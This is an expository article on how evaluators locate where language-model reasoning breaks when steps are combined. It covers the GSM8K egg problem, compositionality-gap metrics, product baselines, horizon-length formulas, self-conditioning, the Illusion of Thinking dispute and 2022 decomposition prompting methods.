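# Locating where language-model reasoning breaks when skills are combined

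## Why a final score does not show which step failed

Benchmarks for language models usually score multi-step problems by final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's last answer is right, regardless of the steps that led to it. This score is easy to compute, but it doesn't show which step failed. A model can often do each step of a problem separately and still fail the whole problem, so some evaluations split problems into steps to find the step or combination of steps that fails.

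### Four ways to get the egg problem wrong

GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of grade-school word problems, includes a problem about how much Janet makes a day from selling eggs. Her ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to show how an evaluator can break a task into steps. Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, has 16 − 7 = 9 left, and makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. A decomposition is a list of smaller questions whose answers together solve the whole problem. Each step needs a sub-skill, which here is addition, subtraction or multiplication. The same problem can have other decompositions. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives a solution that subtracts the three eggs and then the four, so its intermediate results include 13 but not 7.

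Any answer other than 18 scores zero. Suppose a model answers 25 because it multiplied 16 eggs by $2 to get 32, then subtracted the 7 eggs that Janet uses. Its arithmetic is right, but it chose the wrong steps and subtracted eggs from dollars. Another model answers 20 because it added 3 and 4 to get 6, then did everything else correctly. An answer of 14 can come from a model that correctly finds the 7 used eggs and the 9 remaining ones, but then multiplies the 7 by $2 instead of the 9. A model that misreads the question as asking for a week's earnings can do every step properly, multiply by seven and answer 126. A calculator would correct only the answer of 20, because the other three errors are not in the arithmetic.

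All four kinds of error occur in practice. For *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida sorted by hand 583 wrong answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from late 2024, gave on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. The model misunderstood the problem in 185 cases and made a mistake in arithmetic or algebra in 135. In 37 cases it derived the right result but wrote down a different value as its answer. Only 18 cases were classed as "inappropriate strategy", but 77 more involved a theorem that did not fit the problem, and some of those could reasonably be counted as bad planning. Another 15 were not really errors, because the benchmark's answer was wrong or the model's answer was correct.

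Real failures are messier than the invented ones above. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) prints an attempt at the egg problem in which the model first writes that Janet eats 3 of the 16 eggs, then has her sell 12, as if she had used only the four for the muffins. It ends with earnings of $1,150 a day, which nothing earlier in the attempt explains. Researchers also disagree on how to categorize failures. Yoshida and colleagues list 21 kinds, while *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) lists eight, including one for correct reasoning in the wrong output format.

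Counts of failure types can depend on how the failures are labelled. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 label the failures of twelve models on short mathematics problems in eleven languages. The models ranged from weak older ones to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Sonnet 5 itself. One label was for noticing a needed part of the problem and then dropping it, and another was for starting correctly and going wrong later. Sonnet 5 found evidence for more than one type in 50.1% of 1,546 failures. The procedure kept only the first label that matched, so swapping the order of two tests changed the most common failure type in eleven of the twelve models.

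Native speakers who read a sample agreed almost perfectly with the labelling model on which answers were right, but barely more than chance on whether a model had identified something and then dropped it. Most of that disagreement went away once the labelling model received the same instructions as the people. So, at least for weaker models, a claim that most failures are of one kind means little without a description of how the failures were labelled. For Sonnet 5, the overlap between kinds was only 10.9%.

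### Equal scores from different weaknesses

Models with similar scores can fail for different reasons. An and colleagues tested six small models from 2024 and 2025. On a benchmark of date and time arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B scored 19.2% and Granite-3.3-2B scored 18.16%. The Llama model tended to need help with single skills, such as working out a date from a description in ordinary language. The Granite model had trouble more often when it had to combine skills, such as converting units and then calculating with the resulting durations.

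Granite scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, 83.08% to 80.36%, but did worse when An and colleagues tested skills one at a time, averaging 62% to Qwen's 74%. They attribute this partly to extracting quantities from text, which they say Qwen does reliably. But Qwen scored only 25% on that skill, and Granite 11%. A model that could pick out the numbers in only a quarter of cases could hardly solve four word problems in five, so the isolated test of that skill probably measures something else as well.

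### Chains of thought, thinking mode and training

Current models usually write out some reasoning steps before their final answer, called a chain of thought. These steps can improve accuracy and give some indication of how the model reached its answer (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A model may offer both a thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before starting its reply, and a non-thinking mode, in which it starts the reply at once. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a flag in the user's message that switches between the two. A reply in non-thinking mode may still contain a step-by-step solution, as *HyperThink* (2026) points out.

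Whether a model runs in thinking mode can largely determine its score. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved 95.5% of the 1,319 GSM8K problems in non-thinking mode, with each output limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). In thinking mode, under the same limit, it solved 18.4%, because 99.3% of its outputs reached the limit before they were complete. A zero on the egg problem can therefore result from the evaluator's output limit. The 95.5% score also shows how easy GSM8K has become, so the egg problem serves here as an illustration, not as a test of current models.

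A final answer can also be right when a step is wrong. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted the error 3 + 4 = 6 in a chain of thought for the egg problem and had a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model continue from there. The thinking ended at $20, but the final answer was $18, which is correct. Across GSM8K problems with planted errors, the three R1 models in the study gave a right answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of cases. Without planted errors, this happened on at most 1.9% of problems. So in ordinary outputs from these models, the thinking and the answer are usually both right or both wrong, but that may not hold once an evaluator edits the text.

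Developers shape how a model solves such problems partly by training it further after its initial training on general text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers or worked solutions, such as solutions to many problems like Janet's with the sums written out. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and the training rewards it when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. Bengio and colleagues call this type of training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". When the check covers only the last line, an attempt that runs 3 + 4 = 6, 16 − 6 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18 gets the same reward as one with correct steps.

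### Raising the score and finding the fault

People can run almost the same experiment to raise a model's score or to find where its reasoning fails. An and colleagues observe that most methods for breaking a problem into parts are meant to raise accuracy. Their own evaluation inserts correct intermediate answers into the problem to locate the failure. Accuracy then rises on all three of their benchmarks, but they do not count this as an improvement in the models, because the evaluator has done part of the work. If a model reaches 18 when given the 9, but not when given only the 7, the fault lies somewhere around the subtraction. Finding that fault is a success even if the model still scores zero without help.

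A higher final score also does not show what improved. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for outcome-based reinforcement learning, where a model that scores better after training may be planning better, carrying out single steps better or combining them better. The same problem arises when models use more computation. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark about systems that move from state to state, classifies models' failures at different levels of reasoning effort. Failures in applying the rules for moving between states stayed comparatively stable as effort rose, which a single accuracy figure would not show. The failure labels come mainly from other models' reading of the outputs, so Beesetty's warning applies to them.

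Diagnosing errors can lead to tuning. Yoshida and colleagues added a checklist of eight of their frequent error types to the prompt, and accuracy rose for three model families. But the rise alone does not show that those eight types of error became less common.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) restates their finding that models of the GPT-3 family consistently failed questions that needed two facts, even though they could recall each fact separately. One of the 2025 paper's own tasks gives a book's title and asks for its author's year of birth. A model may correctly name John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and 1971 as Boyne's year of birth, but still get the combined question wrong. A composition failure is a wrong answer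 to the whole problem from a model that answers every tested part correctly on its own. "Compositionality gap" is the general name for the shortfall between success on the parts and success on the whole, and papers calculate it in different ways.

The gap also appears in models newer than GPT-3. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at cases where a model got every part right. In those cases, GPT-4o, from 2024, still got the combined answer wrong 49% of the time, while o4-mini, a 2025 model that reasons before answering, got it wrong 18% of the time. The difference was smaller between DeepSeek's V3, at 41%, and its reasoning model R1, at 31%. These figures come from four tasks with 100 examples each, and the reasoning models could use at most 2,000 tokens for reasoning.

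When a model cannot tell whether the telephone or flight came first, it may not know the dates, or it may know both and fail to compare them. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) separate these cases by first checking that a model gives each fact consistently under different wordings. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters passed between 88% and 90% of those checks. On questions that combined two facts a model had given consistently, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The checks make missing facts an unlikely explanation for DeepHermes-3's nine failures. Qwen3 had gone through outcome-based reinforcement learning, whereas DeepHermes had learned by imitating written reasoning, but the comparison cannot settle which training method is better because the samples are small and the models also differ in their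 initial training.

### Where the evidence comes from

The easiest check is to multiply a model's accuracies on the individual steps. If a model gets each of the three egg steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve the whole problem about 73% of the time, so some failures on the whole problem need no explanation beyond errors on single steps. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured argument, multiplies a model's accuracy on single claims to test whether the product accounts for the low rate of fully correct answers.

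Prompting studies change the instructions, for example by asking for a plan first, and measure the effect on accuracy. Other studies test the parts and the whole separately. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with models that take speech as input in *When Capabilities Fail to Compose*. They joined two recordings and asked the model to answer the question spoken in, for example, the woman's voice. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 82% of the spoken mathematics questions correctly when it didn't have to choose between recordings, and 48% when it did. It recognised the speakers' gender 95% of the time but picked the matching recording only 77% of the time, so part of the loss arose between recognising the voice and selecting the right recording.

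With oracle help, the evaluator gives the model correct intermediate information, such as a plan or a step's answer, and sees how much help the model needs. STaD and OracleLadder, the evaluation by Wang and colleagues, both use this method. In first-error localisation, the evaluator instead reads the model's written steps to find the earliest wrong one.

When a model writes no steps, researchers can examine its internal activity. Khandelwal and Pavlick searched Llama 3 (3B)'s activity for the intermediate answer in two-step tasks it had solved. They clearly detected the antonym when the model gave the Spanish for a word's antonym, but detected no trace of the director when it gave the birth year of a film's director.

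Training experiments control what the model learns. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained models on facts about invented people. The models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they nearly always failed when asked directly for the birthday of the person's friend if the person belonged to a group held out from part of the training.

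## How much failure to expect when steps are combined

Multiplying a model's success rates on the separate steps gives the product baseline, the success rate to expect on the whole problem if errors are independent. Two steps at 90% each give a baseline of 81%.

The baseline falls quickly as the number of steps grows. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that makes a single repair correctly 80% of the time. It should complete four independent repairs about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, that is about a quarter of the baseline, and errors on single repairs cannot account for the gap. Earlier edits may have broken code that later repairs depend on, or the agent may have lost track of its goal, but the 10% figure alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

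### When the baseline is fair

The baseline is fair when success on one part has little to do with success on the other. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) apply it to pairs of grade-school problems in which the answer to one becomes a number in the other. The pairing was not strictly random, because they kept the final answer a positive whole number of about the same size, but they did not match the problems by difficulty.

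When one part of a natural problem is hard, the others often are too. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems, half clearly worded and half confusing. A model gets each of two parts right on all the clear problems and 80% of the confusing ones, or 900 problems in total. If its errors on the two parts are independent within the confusing half, it gets both right on 320 of those problems and all 500 clear ones. That makes 820, while the baseline predicts 810. With the same 90% accuracy on each part, the model could get both right on as many as 900 problems, if the two parts always failed together, or as few as 800, if they never did.

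Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying the success rates within each task before averaging over tasks. They also measure each stage's success rate from a state with the earlier stages already complete. If q₁ is the success rate on the first stage, q₂ the rate on the second after a correct first stage, and so on, the chance of completing the task is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Errors don't have to be independent for this calculation to work, but each test must start from a state that the agent would actually reach. An agent that solves the first stage in an unusual but valid way may face a different second stage from the one in the test. The baseline can also be too low, because a model may notice a mistake and correct it.

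### Four scores from the same results

Suppose the model from the example solves 640 of the 1,000 whole problems, and got both parts right on 600 of those. It got both parts right on 820 problems in all, so the other 220 are composition failures. Papers could summarise these results in four ways.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Composition failures among all problems | 220 / 1,000 | 22% |
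| Composition failures among problems with both parts right | 220 / 820 | 27% |
| Composition failures among wrong answers | 220 / 360 | 61% |
| Shortfall from the product baseline | 81% − 64% | 17 points |

The 22% measures the accuracy the model loses to composition failures across the whole test. A model that is bad at the parts can have a low rate on this measure, because it has few problems where a composition failure is possible. The 27% measures how often the model fails to combine steps it can do, so it is better for comparing models. But a stronger model will get both parts right on more problems, and probably on harder ones, so two models' rates cover different sets of problems.

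A developer deciding what to fix would look at the 61% of errors that are composition failures. This share can rise when a model improves, because a model that handles the parts better makes fewer errors of other kinds.

Calculating the 17-point gap requires only three accuracies and no record of which problems went wrong, but losses and gains partly cancel out in the total. The model loses 22 points to composition failures. It gains back 4 points by solving 40 problems on which it had failed at least one part, perhaps because it reached the answer by another route. The remaining 1-point difference arises because the two parts tend to be hard on the same problems, so the model gets both right 82% of the time rather than 81%.

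Researchers use all of these scores, sometimes under the same name. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the compositionality gap as a share of all examples, but their chart shows it as a share of the examples with every part right. The 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini use the chart's definition. Hosseini and colleagues report the difference from the product baseline.

The choice can reverse a comparison. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images. They also tested separately whether each model could extract the necessary values from the image and whether it could answer when given the correct values. The table compares InternVL3.5-8B on charts with Molmo2-O-7B on computer-generated scenes. The two middle rows are the paper's own scores, and the other two are calculated from its accuracies.

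| Score | InternVL on charts | Molmo on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Composition failures among all problems | 25% | 12% |
| Composition failures among problems with both parts right | 29% | 58% |
| Composition failures among wrong answers | 76% | 18% |
| Accuracy against the product baseline | 22 points below | 12 points above |

Molmo looks better on three of the four rows. It extracted the correct values for only 20.9% of the scene questions, so most of its errors started at extraction, and there were few questions for which it had both abilities and could have a composition failure. It failed 58% of those. Its overall accuracy of 32.4% was still above the product baseline, perhaps because some questions ask only for a comparison, which can be right even when the counts are slightly wrong. An evaluator who used only that baseline would therefore find no gap.

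### From two steps to hundreds

The same arithmetic gives the length of task that a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length H at which its success rate has fallen to s, set pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call H the horizon length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Success falls to 50% after 69 steps when p = 0.99 and after 693 steps when p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so a tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times as long. On a single-step test, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that slowing progress on short benchmarks can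 hide fast progress on long tasks. The horizon is shorter when the user needs higher reliability. At p = 0.99, a user who wants 80% success gets only about 22 steps.

The formula holds only if the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions for illustration, then test whether real models satisfy them. The true horizon is shorter than the formula predicts if errors become more common as the task goes on, and longer if the model corrects some of its errors.

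A graph of success against task length is not enough to show whether the error rate rises during a task. Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that the curve falls even when the error rate is constant. An evaluator has to measure the error rate at each step.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues gave the model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge because the model is given both the sequence of words and the dictionary. It only has to look up each number and add it.

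Task accuracy here is the share of runs in which every total so far is correct. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If a model writes 58 instead of 57 and then correctly updates 58 to −6, it has failed the task but got its last turn right.

The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all from 2025. The models had to give each total without writing any steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Reaching 50% at turn 15 corresponds to an average of about 95.5% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both started nearly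 perfect.

The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When Sinha and colleagues supplied the numbers and asked for a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the models also had to look up the numbers. The researchers conclude that most of the difficulty comes from keeping track of the total while doing something else.

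Some of the recorded errors were formatting errors. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" in the answer field, and the evaluators marked this wrong because the experiment did not allow written working. That model's results therefore partly measure whether it followed the output format. The other models broke the format less often.

### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was wrong for these models. The growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused the drop. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers was wrong and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

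Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. When the researchers made some of the earlier answers wrong, keeping the length the same, accuracy dropped further, and it kept dropping as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the text it is continuing. They suggest that this has the same origin as a model's useful ability to pick up a task from examples, since in both cases the model continues the pattern in the text.

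Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in those histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all from late 2024 or 2025 and run without thinking mode, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

The wrong answers were artificial, so the experiment shows that errors can lead to more errors, but not how much of the decline in an ordinary run comes from this. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and in 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are loose because they include any run whose notes described an agent repeating or building on its earlier mistakes.

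The effect disappeared in thinking mode, where Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for a correct result instead of continuing a pattern, and the conversation no longer contains the thinking from earlier turns, so those turns can influence the model less. They also noticed that the models did not refer back to earlier totals in their thinking. The models may therefore have added up the whole list again in each turn instead of updating a running total, in which case thinking mode changed the task as well as how the models did it.

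Other remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models continued to self-condition even when they wrote a chain of thought. An instruction to check earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checking soon filled the available context. The same instruction made almost no difference to Qwen3 in thinking mode. Showing the model only the most recent turns did help, and it suits this task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

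Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to 99.8%, a difference that a short test would hardly detect. These models date from late 2024 or 2025, so their results do not show the limit of current models.

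### Errors that grow and errors that do not

Error rates can rise in only part of a task. Serval had Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode, keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step, the model had to write a counter, process a new record by copying its code and adding two numbers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before. The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. The error rate in processing records stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data do not rule out a moderate rise. The rate of first errors in flagging repeated records rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

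Part of that rise occurred because later steps included harder cases, since a record from 150 or 300 steps earlier can only reappear late in a run. The model did not get worse at recognising records from 5 or 40 steps earlier, but it wrongly flagged new records as repeats 39 times after step 200, compared with once before. Serval's design cannot separate the effects of time, text length and the growing number of codes to remember.

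The counter's perfect accuracy depended on the surrounding text. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs. In a follow-up, Serval raised the counter by 10 once during the conversation. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it. When a reminder of the right value came before each message, the model returned to the right count within two steps.

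The assumption of no self-correction was therefore accurate for this counter. But the persistent error was not self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' sense, because a model that adds one to a wrong counter still updates it correctly.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A few months before the running-total study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) argued that long puzzles expose a limit in how models reason. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. A program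 checked every move.

Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, among others. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and eventually reached almost zero. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although most were well below their token limit. When the prompt included a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues took this as further evidence of a limit in reasoning, since following a method should be much easier than finding one.

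Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments' design caused much of the collapse. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the evaluation counted those cases as failures. In Tower of Hanoi, a list of moves for 13 or more disks would also approach or exceed the models' output limits. Lawsen accepts that most models failed before nine disks, well within those limits, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

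Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but weaker evidence that they could carry it out, because a computer would make the moves and the program is a standard textbook exercise.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but their main results remained. Models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before reaching any output limit. The researchers also gave models the method for a third puzzle, Checker Jumping, in case the Tower of Hanoi was too familiar for the instructions to matter,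 and again saw no meaningful improvement.

Sinha and colleagues argue instead that the models know what to do but fail in carrying it out, because they begin by following a correct plan for many moves. The horizon formula somewhat supports this. If half of all attempts at the eight-disk puzzle go wrong by move 40, the error rate is about 1.7% per move, and only about 1% of attempts would get through all 255 moves. An early first error is what compounding errors would produce, and it is evidence against an output limit as the cause.

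But a constant error rate does not explain all the results. At 1.7% per move, about four in ten attempts at the five-disk puzzle would fail, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The same model made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. The execution account fits River Crossing least well, since Claude got only about four moves into a solution. Choosing a safe boatload requires some search, and Shojaee and colleagues did not test whether supplying a method would help with this puzzle. They suggest that the models had seen few examples of it in training.

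### What a sudden collapse can mean

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that accuracy can decline this steeply without a breakdown in the model's reasoning. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking on, a simple rule for every move in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the rightmost 1, whose position from the right determines which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves.

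Across eight repetitive tasks, they found that a constant, independent error rate fitted the results poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that selects relevant earlier text. These inaccuracies are correlated, and the model produces a wrong token when their total passes a threshold. For a task of length c, they derive the accuracy

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

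where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The value r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Both come from fitting the formula to the data.

With q = 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gives 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Accuracy stays high for longer under Raju and Netrapalli's formula and then falls more steeply, even though the model works the same way on long tasks.

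The formula fitted most of their data well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fitted once they told the model which addition method to use, which led them to suggest that the model had been using different methods for different lengths. A good fit to accuracy also cannot confirm what happens inside a model. Their formula covers a narrow class of tasks, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that no theory can yet predict how performance declines over long tasks in general.

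Both sides agree that models from 2025 could fail at a long procedure even when given the method. They disagree partly over how to define reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include following logical steps reliably, while Sinha and colleagues separate planning from execution and attribute these failures to execution. The distinction affects what a developer would try next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, by dividing the steps among many agents and having them vote on each one. Voting can correct occasional mistakes in a known procedure, but it would help less if most of the agents chose the same wrong move.

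Results on puzzles with less of a fixed procedure still support the other side of the argument. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes failures on Sudoku, graph colouring and similar problems to models being unable to keep many constraints consistent at once. Models could describe the rules correctly and still give answers that broke them.

### Measurements from 2026

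In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested how far a model could carry exact values through a long calculation. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, calculate MD5 codes, which are fixed-length fingerprints of a text. This takes 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. With one provider, 34 of 105 logged runs produced a final code, and 21 of those were correct.

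Pai and Xian contrast the 21 successes in 34 runs with the 14% success rate that 99% accuracy per call would predict. But the same formula predicts the observed rate if accuracy per call is about 99.75%, so the result is evidence that the steps are very reliable and doesn't count against the formula. If the 71 runs without a final code count as failures, the success rate drops to 20%, although some of those were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

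The errors were not evenly spread, which conflicts with a constant error rate. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, and no successful run did. Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. But in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 did well in thinking mode without its earlier thinking. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can easily add up a list of numbers again, while redoing an MD5 calculation would take many steps.

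Newer models also do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event must cause the next. On one of its tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Fable 5.1 working in Claude Code at 13 stages were about a fifth of their scores on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it worked in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model also affects its score. Compounding alone could cause such a decline, but the longer tasks may also have harder stages.

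To find out whether an agent's earlier work makes later work harder, an evaluator can test the same stage from a correct starting point and from the one the agent produced. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a series, 318 were on bugs the same agents had fixed when they started from correct code.

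## What prompting studies measure and what they leave out

Changing the prompt can make a model split a problem into steps without training or access to the model's internal activity. Several papers from 2022 introduced methods for this and mostly tested them by comparing final-answer accuracy with and without the method. An and colleagues cite three of these papers as work that doesn't systematically diagnose failures. This criticism is largely fair, but the papers contain more diagnosis than their headline results suggest.

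### One question through four methods

Suppose a model has two documents and must say what government position was later held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document says Shirley Temple played the role. The other lists her later posts, including Chief of Protocol of the United States, the expected answer. This is a two-hop question, because the model needs the name from one document before it can find the post in the other.

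In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) show the model a few questions with worked solutions before asking a new question. The model imitates those solutions when it answers. Asked which government post the actress who played Corliss Archer held, it writes that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer, that Temple served as Chief of Protocol, and that the answer is therefore Chief of Protocol. It plans, looks up the facts and combines them in a single reply.

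In least-to-most prompting, the model finishes planning before it answers any question. In the version that Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) describe in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the first prompt shows examples of breaking questions down, and the model returns an easier question, such as who played Corliss Archer. The second prompt asks that question. The third repeats that question with the model's answer, "Shirley Temple", and adds the original question.

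*Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the model writes one sub-question at a time and answers it in a separate call before writing the next. The model first writes a sub-question about who played Corliss Archer. Once it has the answer, it can include Temple's name in the second sub-question. After answering that, it outputs a statement that no questions remain and gives the final answer. Each call has its own worked examples, chosen to resemble the current step.

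*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) treats the plan like a computer program. A model called the decomposer writes each sub-question and names the "handler" that should answer it. For the film question, the handler could be a search engine followed by a model that reads the results. For a sum, it could be a calculator. A handler can also split its sub-question further.

### The results of 2022

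Wei and colleagues compared prompts whose examples included worked solutions with prompts whose examples gave only answers. On GSM8K, worked solutions more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Worked solutions helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. On single-step problems, worked solutions raised scores very little or lowered them.

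Zhou and colleagues compared least-to-most prompting with chain-of-thought prompting on code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. In one task, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a list. In another, SCAN, it has to translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions.

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters of 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
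| Last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, two steps | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

The advantage was huge where the splitting is mechanical and small on word problems. On two-step word problems, chain-of-thought prompting was slightly ahead.

These scores are now out of date. Models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning write out steps without seeing any examples. Qwen3.5-27B scores 95.5% on GSM8K in non-thinking mode, far above anything in the table. In 2025, GPT-5 in thinking mode could look up and add more than 2,000 numbers in one turn, so a current model hardly needs a special prompt to get through a list of 12 words. Dua and colleagues had already written that the right amount of splitting depends on the model, and that newer models might not need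 any for the questions they had studied.

They also expected that harder tasks would still need splitting, and some do. The system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi divided the puzzle's million moves among many agents. Composition failures also persist in reasoning models, since Khandelwal and Pavlick found them in o4-mini.

### What a higher score can hide

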